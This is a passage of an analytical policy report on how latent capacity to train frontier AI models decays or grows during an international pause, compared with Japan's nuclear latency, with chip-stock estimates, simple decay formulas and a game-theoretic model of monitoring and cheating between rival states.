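AI developers publish far more about their work than weapons designers do, but training a large model still depends on experience. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a guide of more than 200 pages on how it had trained a small model, SmolLM3. The team had already processed a trillion tokens when the results began to look worse than expected. They traced the problem to an error in the random numbers that linked GPUs used to set up their parts of the model, and restarted the run. The team had trained several models successfully before, and they noticed the fault only because they had a good idea of what normal progress looks like.

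The guide lets the next team avoid that error. AI differs here from weapons design, where the person who tried to write the textbook gave up and could not have published it. A state can also store much of the skill in AI as software and run it again later, but it cannot store the judgement to know which of ten odd-looking measurements matters, especially on new chips that fail in new ways.

In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and about two years. When Sam Altman asked how many people it would take to train GPT-4 again, one of them guessed five to ten. That guess was for a team with OpenAI's current code, data and machines, so a team that had broken up years before would need more people. But it suggests that a state could keep the skill to reach a fixed AI target with a very small staff, if they kept practising. The OpenAI staff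 also said that knowing somebody else has done something makes it much easier to do, and MacKenzie makes nearly the same point about the bomb.

AI systems may come to hold some of this skill themselves. In mid-2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere gave AI agents nineteen tasks, each to reproduce a known improvement in the training of a small language model. The agents struggled even when they were given a detailed description of the improvement, so the missing part was arguably tacit. Models have improved so much since then that the result is of little use as a guide to late 2026, but the test would be well worth repeating. In Epoch AI's office tests, however, even the best models fell short of the standard for employees, so experienced people still have something to add.

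If the models do reach that level, the comparison with nuclear weapons changes. A retired engineer's skill leaves with them, but a model that can find the fault in a training run keeps that ability for as long as someone keeps a copy and the chips to run it. A state could then store engineering skill along with its weights. The skill would hardly fade, but it could become obsolete, because the models would know nothing about methods or chips developed after their training ended. The state would still need a few people who could tell when the models were wrong.

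### Decay time and rebuilding time

Latent capacity that decays quickly may still be worth having if its owner can restore it quickly. The table lists how long each interruption lasted and how long recovery took.

| Capacity | Interruption | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Production ended by the 1990s | 8 years from the start of the programme in 2000 |
| First certified core after Rocky Flats | Production ended in 1989 | 11 years from the decision in 1996 |
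| Certified cores at Los Alamos | Production ended in 2012 | 12 years until the next one |
| Reprocessing at Rokkasho | Last tests with spent fuel in 2008 | Still unfinished after 17 years, at the end of 2025 |
| A near-frontier model at Meta | Fell behind in April 2025 | About 10 months from the reorganisation in June |

The prospects for rebuilding look far better in AI, especially given how quickly newcomers have caught up. Their speed is also more impressive than it first appears. xAI caught up with the frontier of February 2025, which was well ahead of the frontier when the company began. An isolated state might have reached only the earlier frontier. xAI got further because it could draw on progress elsewhere through new chips, new recruits and published papers.

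An agreement or an embargo could cut off all three. If Nvidia's chips were no longer for sale, a state without chip factories would have to build its own, which is slow even for the best manufacturers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, after bringing in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Few states could do it as fast, and hardly any could make the necessary equipment. If the state already had chips in storage, the 122 days at Memphis would be a better guide to how long rebuilding would take, as long as it had also kept the buildings, the power supply and people who had done the work recently.

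The nuclear recovery times could also be shorter in an emergency. The American programmes still had working warheads, so a delay was expensive and embarrassing but not dangerous. A frightened government would accept risks that the NNSA's safety rules forbid and settle for a cruder product.

For AI, an emergency could instead lengthen the time needed to rebuild. xAI, DeepSeek and Meta bought chips and hired people when most governments allowed it. If an international pause broke down, every state with a latent capacity would want the same chips and the same few thousand engineers at once, and the countries that had the chips would probably stop selling them.

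## Industry statistics: what civil activity keeps in working order

Companies would probably go on running existing AI models for paying customers even if governments halted the development of new ones. This would keep chips, power supplies and some technical skills in use at no cost to the state. Commerce has helped sustain nuclear latency too, although people who make this argument sometimes say it never did. Japan got its plutonium, and its experience of handling it, through companies that sell electricity.

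### Japan's option as a by-product of electricity

Power reactors that run on uranium inevitably produce plutonium, and they provide steady work for nuclear engineers and plant operators. Japan had 15 operational reactors at the end of March 2026 and another eight under safety review, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026). nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that in July the government set its first numerical targets since the Fukushima disaster for replacing reactors. It wants to replace up to five by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, and a new law allows public financing for the work.

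Commerce supports uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb's core, even more directly. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, so utilities pay for it, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel could also enrich it for weapons. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, had 30% of the world market in 2022. This business put the Netherlands on Whitlark and Mehta's list of latent states that never had a weapons programme. JNFL, the company behind the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, also enriches uranium and added enrichment capacity in November 2025.

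### Who pays for reprocessing

Few customers would choose reprocessing on price. Since 2016, Japanese law has required power companies to pay a levy on the spent fuel their reactors produce. The levy goes to NuRO, a statutory body that commissions JNFL to do the reprocessing, and the public ultimately pays through electricity bills. Before then, each power company kept its own reserve for this purpose. The government changed the system when it opened the electricity market to competition, because a bankrupt company could have left the work unfunded.

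The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that reprocessing and making mixed-oxide fuel account for only about 5% of the cost of nuclear power, or roughly 0.6 yen out of at least 12.6 yen per kilowatt-hour. But in 2016 the Asahi Shimbun newspaper calculated from customs data that mixed-oxide fuel for the Takahama power station cost about 900 million yen per assembly, nine times as much as fresh uranium fuel.

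A rough calculation for Rokkasho gives a similar ratio. NuRO has estimated the lifetime cost of reprocessing there at around 15 trillion yen. If the plant ran at its full capacity of 800 tonnes a year for forty years, that would be about 470 million yen per tonne of spent fuel. According to the Commission, each tonne yields about 230 kg of new fuel, made up of 100 kg of mixed-oxide fuel and 130 kg of fuel made from recovered uranium. The reprocessing alone would therefore cost about 2 billion yen per tonne of recycled fuel, compared with perhaps 200 million for a tonne of ordinary fuel at 2016 prices. Uranium has become more expensive since then, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

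The government has other reasons for reprocessing. It wants to depend less on imported uranium, and the Commission estimates that reprocessing cuts the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter. The power companies also need somewhere to send their spent fuel. The Nation's *N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant in Northeastern Japan Shown to Press* (2025) reports that Rokkasho's delay of more than 25 years has forced them to store it at their power stations. Cancelling the plant would make the storage problem worse, because Aomori Prefecture has a written understanding that the spent fuel already at Rokkasho will be removed if reprocessing does not go ahead.

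Policy also limits how much plutonium the plant may separate. Japan has promised to hold no plutonium without a specified purpose, and NuRO plans its reprocessing with that promise in mind. Its current plan, set out in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, is to reprocess nothing in the 2026 financial year, 70 tonnes in 2027, and 170 tonnes (about a fifth of the plant's capacity) in 2028. A new plant would start slowly anyway. The work planned for 2028 would still recover 1.4 tonnes of plutonium in a year when the power companies expect to use none.

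Those dates may already be outdated. In July an official from the national energy agency told Aomori's governor that Rokkasho might be late again and that the state would take responsibility for managing progress, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). The economy ministry, METI, is also paying for a 2014–2031 research programme on reprocessing spent mixed-oxide fuel.

Britain's Thorp plant at Sellafield, which had reprocessed fuel for Japanese and other foreign utilities, closed in 2018 because too few of them had placed new orders. Commerce has therefore supported nuclear latency unevenly. It pays for reactors and enrichment, but reprocessing, which gives Japan its separated plutonium, depends on policy.

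### Why companies keep buying AI chips

AI companies replace their chips without a levy to fund them, because they expect customers to pay for what the new chips produce. In 2026 the companies could not buy enough chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, since new factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026).

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. At 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84% is less than two years old. No nuclear industry renews its equipment nearly this fast or needs to, but in AI the rapid replacement offsets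 obsolescence.

A few developers use much of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, counting chips by how many H100s they equal in peak calculating speed:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
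| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the world's total. OpenAI's share is the best documented because the company has disclosed its power use, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

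### What an inference fleet maintains

Answering a customer's question exercises most of a data centre's systems. The network sends the question to a group of chips that hold a copy of the model. The chips process it and generate the answer one token at a time, drawing power and giving off heat that the cooling system removes. If a chip fails, monitoring software moves the work to another group and a technician replaces the part.

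A company that does this millions of times an hour finds a leaking cooling loop or a bad batch of cables much sooner than the owner of a stored reserve would. It also has to keep its grid connection, supply of spare parts and staff who know the site. Its software engineers get regular practice fitting models onto new chips and tracing faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. All of this would help a state that wanted to resume frontier development.

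Customers do not pay for training runs as such, and during a pause nobody else would pay for them either. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, which had the larger share in 2024. Most of that 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a pause stopped the experiments, OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers and keep the hardware in good order, but its researchers would lose their practice in designing models and judging from small tests what will work at large scale.

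Data preparation would lapse too. Developers clean huge collections of text, hire specialists to write difficult problems and build simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. An inference business would still collect its customers' conversations, some of which it may be allowed to use for training, but these can't replace the other kinds of data. If the pause still let companies adapt existing models for customers, they would maintain some of their training skills at small scale. Otherwise a government would have to pay a team to keep practising, much as the Japanese levy pays for operators at an idle reprocessing plant.

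### Switching from inference to training

Most AI chips, including Nvidia's H100 and B200 and Google's TPUs, can both train models and run them, but the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. To generate an answer, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters most. Training processes many examples at once and depends more on calculating speed. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China under American export rules, is an extreme case. It reads its memory slightly faster than an H100 but has only about 15% of the H100's speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

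The industry's inference capacity has been growing faster than its raw computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's inference index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. An analyst who assumed that a country's training capacity had grown as fast as the number of agents it could run would overestimate its training capacity.

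Networks probably limit the switch from serving models to training them more than chips do. A company serving customers can run hundreds of separate copies of a model, each on its own small group of chips, and the groups exchange little data. In training, all the groups work on the same model and have to combine their results after each step. Suppose each group of 64 chips holds one copy of a trillion-parameter model, and each correction to a parameter takes two bytes. Each chip then has about 31 gigabytes of corrections to combine with those from other groups, and the usual method requires it to send about twice that amount. At 50 gigabytes a second, typical of a good training cluster, this takes a little over a second. On a network a tenth as fast, it takes more than twelve seconds, and the chips may sit idle for much of that time.

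Engineers can work around a slow network by having groups of chips train separately for a hundred steps or more before comparing results, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. The next year, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That model was far smaller than a frontier model, and it is less clear how well the method works at the largest scale. Training also makes thousands of chips start and pause in unison, so an inference site used for training may need extra equipment to smooth its power demand.

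Reinforcement learning, one part of modern training, needs much less conversion. A model attempts a task many times, and developers adjust it to favour the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts is inference, which a fleet built to serve customers already does well. Such a fleet becomes more useful to developers as they rely more on this method.

The easiest sites to convert to training would be the ones that companies built for it. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. If the owners used these sites to serve customers during a pause but left the fast networks in place, they could probably resume training within weeks. A site built only for inference might need new switches and cabling, which could take months to arrive if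 everyone ordered them at once. Switching to training would also cut off service to customers, who by then might include hospitals and the armed forces.

### The longer way from a reactor to a weapon

A power company that wanted to contribute to a bomb would need to take many more steps. Spent fuel must cool for years before a reprocessing plant can accept it. At Rokkasho, the plutonium would leave the plant mixed with uranium, and a neighbouring factory would make it into reactor fuel. Japanese law restricts this work to peaceful purposes, and IAEA inspectors check the material at each stage.

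To make a weapon, Japan would have to divert material from civil use in defiance of the inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. Japan would also be breaking or leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and breaching agreements with the United States and other countries that supplied its fuel and equipment. Those countries could cut off supplies to its remaining reactors. The weapons work would begin only after the diversion, and power companies have no practice in it.

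By contrast, an AI company that moves chips from serving customers to training uses the same buildings and many of the same staff, and no international inspectorate would notice. This makes latent AI capacity quicker to use, but also makes it harder for a state to convince others that it is holding back. An AI company runs finished models every day and owns most of what it would need to train another, whereas commercial nuclear work maintains skills only up to a point well short of making a bomb.

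### Where the chips are and who controls them

The benefits of this commerce are very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, and Japan's share may be about 5%. The figure for Japan is a rough estimate based on ordinary servers. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) counts 2.2 million installed in Japan and 33.4 million in the United States, but AI chips may not be divided between the two countries in the same proportion.

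Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google had about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies at just over 5%. That is about half of China's share by location, partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Counting them would raise the Chinese share to 8% or 9%.

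A chip's location and ownership don't show who is using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. Plutonium can also be held outside its owner's country, as more than three quarters of Japan's stock is in Britain and France, but unlike chips, it can't be used remotely.

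A government planning for an emergency needs to know which chips it could commandeer. Japanese police could enter an American company's data centre in Osaka within minutes, but the company might still control, possibly from the United States, the software that assigns work to the machines and the keys that unlock their data. The company could lock the system, or the US government could forbid it to help. Japanese engineers could in principle erase everything and install their own software, but this might take weeks and would leave them without the manufacturer's support. A government should therefore count foreign-owned chips as part of its reserve only if it has skilled staff of its own, and even then it should count only some of them.

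Publicly owned chips are more dependable but far fewer. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology runs an AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200 GPUs. OpenAI was using about 280 times as much compute at the end of 2025. ABCI 3.0 could run a stored model for many government offices and train a modest one, but it would not keep Japan near the frontier.

### What happens when the market stops cooperating

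There is good reason to worry about a fall in AI investment, though it would hurt less than one might expect, at least in the first few years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by the five largest American owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so the owners were relying increasingly on investors and lenders as well as customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centres serve as collateral for loans.

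However, compute sales have grown so fast that they could fall a long way before the stock of working chips began to shrink. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter's sales equal about a fifth of all the compute sold so far. If sales stayed at that level, they would add about 80% to the stock in a year. They would have to drop by about 95% before new chips only replaced those that failed, assuming Titan's failure rate of 4% a year. Owners would also keep existing chips running as long as the income covered the electricity bill, and a government could buy the equipment of bankrupt companies cheaply.

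Researchers would be harder to keep than machines, since companies that lose their funding dismiss researchers long before they switch off working hardware. Japan's reprocessing policy retains staff better than the market does, and it did so even before the levy existed. All of the country's reactors were out of service from September 2013 to August 2015, but the power companies kept paying for Rokkasho and JNFL kept its staff.

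A country under an export ban would keep its existing chips but could not get more. Measured against a fixed standard, its capacity would fall only as those chips wore out. But if the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country's share would fall to 40% of its starting level after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. China has had some experience of this, though it has its own chip industry. Official Nvidia exports to China paused in 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute, measured by rated speed. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Japan makes much of the world's chip-making material and equipment but no leading AI chip, so it would be even less able to replace imports.

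Such bans can also change quickly in either direction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China, and a rule in January introduced case-by-case licences. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. A state that relied on buying chips in an emergency would depend on US export policy at the time.

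A cloud owner's refusal to provide service would take effect fastest. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Two months later Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit over its surveillance of Palestinians. These customers lost office software and data storage, but a provider could withdraw AI computing just as easily. A government that rents its capacity could lose all of it within hours, even if every chip still worked. It could limit the damage by storing its model weights and data outside the provider's systems and owning enough chips to run its most important services while it looked for another supplier.

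## Formal models: whether latent capacity shrinks or grows during a pause

Suppose a government buys 10,000 Nvidia H100s for a reserve and never adds to it. Whether the reserve gains or loses value over the next three years depends mainly on what everyone else does. A simple model with three inputs shows how, but it is only an illustration because it holds each input constant and ignores staff, electricity and everything else except chips and methods.

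### A reserve that never grows

Each year a share w of the chips fails, so (1 − w)^t of them still work after t years. Frontier developers multiply their compute by g each year, and better methods multiply the results from a given amount of compute by a. Both measures of capacity start at 1. If the state can learn every new method, a helps the state and the frontier equally and cancels out:

capacity relative to the frontier = ((1 − w) / g)^t

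The frontier's growth makes no difference to a fixed target, but better methods bring the target closer:

capacity against a fixed standard = ((1 − w) × a)^t

Reasonable values are 5% for w, slightly above the failure rate on Titan; 2.5 for g, the yearly growth in chip sales in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*; and 6 for a, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Years | Relative to the frontier | Against a fixed standard |
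|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 14% | 32 times |
| 3 | 5.5% (about one eighteenth) | 185 times |

An H100 can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training ran at 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer operations than that for most of its 2026 models. Three years later, the surviving chips could train an equally good model in about a day and a half. If frontier training compute had also grown 2.5-fold a year, they would need more than fourteen years to match the newest frontier model.

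These times cover only the final training run. Engineers would still need weeks or months to prepare data, run small experiments and find faults, so the total breakout time would fall by a much smaller factor than the training time. A 185-fold gain in capacity also would not make the resulting model 185 times as good.

### If new methods stay secret

If the state cannot learn the new methods, because companies keep them secret or governments restrict publication, its relative capacity is ((1 − w) / (g × a))^t, or about one 3,900th after three years. Against the fixed standard, its capacity falls to 86% through wear alone. If the state's own researchers doubled algorithmic efficiency every year, after three years it would have almost seven times its starting capacity against the fixed standard, but still only about one 490th relative to the frontier.

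Even published methods may help a small reserve less than they help the frontier. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help mainly in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that uses only part of the model for each token ("mixture of experts") might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If many methods behave like this, *a* does not cancel out completely, and the reserve falls behind faster than the first formula implies.

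### When the frontier stands still

Once governments agree to stop training more capable models, the frontier stops moving and becomes a fixed standard. The reserve then grows 185-fold on both measures if researchers keep finding and publishing better methods, but falls to 86% of its starting level on both if research stops too.

A pause might also let states keep buying chips to run existing models. If the state's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, net of failures, its capacity would rise about sixteenfold in three years even without new methods. The table shows how long the training run would take after three years in each case, compared with 290 days at the start.

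| During the three years | To match the best model of year 0 | To match the best model of year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Others race on and share their methods | 1.6 days | 14 years |
| Others race on and keep their methods secret | 11 months | over 3,000 years |
| Frontier frozen, methods still improving | 1.6 days | 1.6 days |
| Frontier frozen, methods halted, state's chips growing 2.5-fold a year | 19 days | 19 days |
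| Frontier frozen, methods and chip purchases halted | 11 months | 11 months |

Latent AI capacity therefore decays while others keep advancing the frontier, but it can grow while the frontier is frozen. In that case, a pause shortens the breakout time of the states that comply with it.

Better methods would shorten everyone else's breakout time too. If methods improved sixfold a year, a job that took 10,000 H100s at the start would take fewer than fifty after three years. The state with the original reserve could break out sooner, but many countries and companies that previously had no chance of breaking out could also do so. The state's advantage over other latent states would not grow if they had access to the same methods.

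This also weakens any agreement that limits only the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10^24 operations. At a sixfold yearly gain, a run of that size would achieve after three years what took more than 2 × 10^26 operations at the start. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, therefore also proposes restricting research into better algorithms.

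Plutonium has no equivalent of g or a. After three years, 99.7% of the Japanese stock in Britain would remain, whether or not other countries built more weapons. With a gain like the one in AI, a bomb that needs 8 kg of plutonium today would need only 43 grams three years later, which is too little to sustain a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity that older enrichment plants used, but they do not increase the number of bombs a state can make from plutonium it already has.

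### How much the inputs matter

Wear hardly affects these results. With the lowest and highest failure rates from the chip records, 0.8% and 9% a year, relative capacity after three years is 1/16 or 1/21 instead of 1/18. The growth of the frontier matters more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than chip sales. At that rate, the relative capacity of a fixed reserve would fall to about 1/146 in three years.

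Estimates of a vary widely. The same report gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold, and calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compares individual models directly. It finds yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable.

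MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. The older threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, while MIRI's includes later stages. In principle, MIRI's figure is more relevant to a latent state because it measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. But some of those developers probably trained on the outputs of stronger models, which an isolated state might be unable to do.

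| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Capacity against a fixed standard after three years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times |
| 3 | 23 times |
| 6 | 185 times |
| 10 | about 860 times |
| 16 | about 3,500 times |
| 60 | about 185,000 times |

The 185-fold gain is therefore only a rough guide, though the direction is the same for every value in the table. A very small reserve may be an exception, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much past progress depended on scale. In training runs of 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only twentyfold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that pace, a reserve would only about double its capacity in three years. But 10,000 H100s could perform 10^16 operations in a fraction of a second, so the finding applies more to tiny projects than to a national reserve.

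The same work finds that progress was very uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. A three-year pause might include a breakthrough of that size or none, and a constant yearly rate doesn't account for that variation.

### Better methods need chips too

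The model treats a and g as independent, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that progress depends on the compute available for experiments and that ideas may become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the second would eventually halve the first.

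If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still make progress, but the percentage gain would shrink each year. Suppose that efficiency starts out improving at the present rate of sixfold a year, but research then adds the same absolute amount each year instead of compounding. Over three years, efficiency would rise 6.4-fold instead of 216-fold, and the reserve's capacity about 5.5-fold instead of 185-fold. A pause that capped chips would therefore greatly slow the growth of latent capacity, even if it placed no limits on research.

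Whitfill and colleagues tested only one of their model's predictions, on two families of AI models, and do not consider the result decisive. The main version of their model also assumes that the need to run experiments limits progress more than a shortage of researchers does. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster on existing chips. If that feedback loop is possible, capping chips might not slow improvements in methods much.

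Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI systems. If a pause cut research compute to a tenth but left labour unchanged, progress would continue at about 35% of its previous pace. The yearly gain would fall from sixfold to about 1.9-fold, and the reserve would gain almost sixfold over three years. This is close to the previous result, though the two calculations rest on different assumptions.

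### Gan's model of a mutual pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how shorter breakout times would affect an agreement between rivals. The model has a leading country and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the follower is six months behind.

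The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models, and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops, diffusion is fast at first but slows as the gap narrows. The follower has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

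Both countries now agree to a 36-month pause. They stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips, which doubles their compute every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. Each country's research capacity therefore doubles every year.

A follower that began to cheat on the first day would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and if it waited two years, 5.74 months. After two years, the leader would have less than half as long to notice the cheating and restart its own programme, even though neither side's models would have improved or got worse. Gan calls this time the response window, which is shorter than the catch-up time if the leader needs time to restart.

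After two years the follower's research capacity has quadrupled, but its catch-up time has fallen only by about half, because diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first and extra chips do not speed up diffusion. Without diffusion, the window would shrink faster. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even on the first day.

### The critical window

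Monitoring has to detect cheating while the other country can still respond. In Gan's model, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other stays paused because it fails to respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, both countries race and each gets 1.0.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than racing. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of escaping detection falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of finding the secret programme within the window, but they have to search harder to maintain that chance as the window shrinks.

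Looking harder costs more. In Gan's main example, a monitoring system that would find a secret programme once a month on average costs each country 27 units, and a less intensive system costs proportionately less. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so the most they will buy is 1.5/27, or about one finding every 18 months. The shortest window in which that much monitoring still deters cheating is the critical window:

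critical window = ln(gain from cheating / gain from cooperation) ÷ most monitoring either country will buy = ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ (1.5/27) ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, so both countries would rather race. The table gives the last month in which cooperation can be sustained.

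| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Takes one month to restart | Takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

By month 31.8, so little of the 36-month pause is left that a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Gan's game no longer applies at that point, so the agreement does not collapse then.

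Deterrence may not be enough to make a pause safe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would buy, even at the start of the pause. The model relies on both governments weighing their payoffs correctly, which is a strong assumption when the stakes include control of superhuman AI.

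### The assumptions behind the dates

The dates depend on invented payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and presents the dates as conditional on the chosen inputs. Small changes in those inputs can shift the dates by months. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a contested race instead of 50%, the follower has more reason to cheat, and the last month in which cooperation can be sustained falls from 18.9 to 10.8. If both countries had to match each other's safety research during the pause, cooperation would become safer and last until month 25.5.

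Whether cooperation can be sustained also depends on the risk of catastrophe. Gan's main game assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, which gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating.

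Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. A pause might slow growth further, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for research. If compute doubled every three months instead, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

The most debatable assumption is that even a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered were reaching that milestone first, the follower's cheating would achieve nothing. The game describes the real stakes only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack or a military crisis.

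### Capping chip production as well

Gan's window shrinks only because compute grows. If the agreement also froze both countries' stocks of chips, the follower would take as long to catch up in the third year of the pause as in the first. Setting compute growth to zero in Gan's equation, with the other parameters unchanged, gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 months because the follower no longer gains chips while catching up. Chip wear would lengthen it slightly more.

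A looser cap that let the industry keep selling chips at its latest quarterly rate would slow the growth of research capacity but not stop it. The world's stock of chips would be about 2.6 times its starting size after two years, compared with 16 times in Gan's model. By Gan's rule, research capacity would grow 1.6-fold instead of fourfold.

Plan A, a US–Chinese agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, takes a middle course. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it, countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive after twelve months' worth of full-speed progress. Under Gan's formula for two equally capable countries, cooperation then lasts until month 12.4 if compute doubles twice a year, and until about month 22 if it doubles once. Plan A's pause would last five years, so even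 at the slower rate cooperation would fail well before the end unless monitoring became cheaper or the terms improved.

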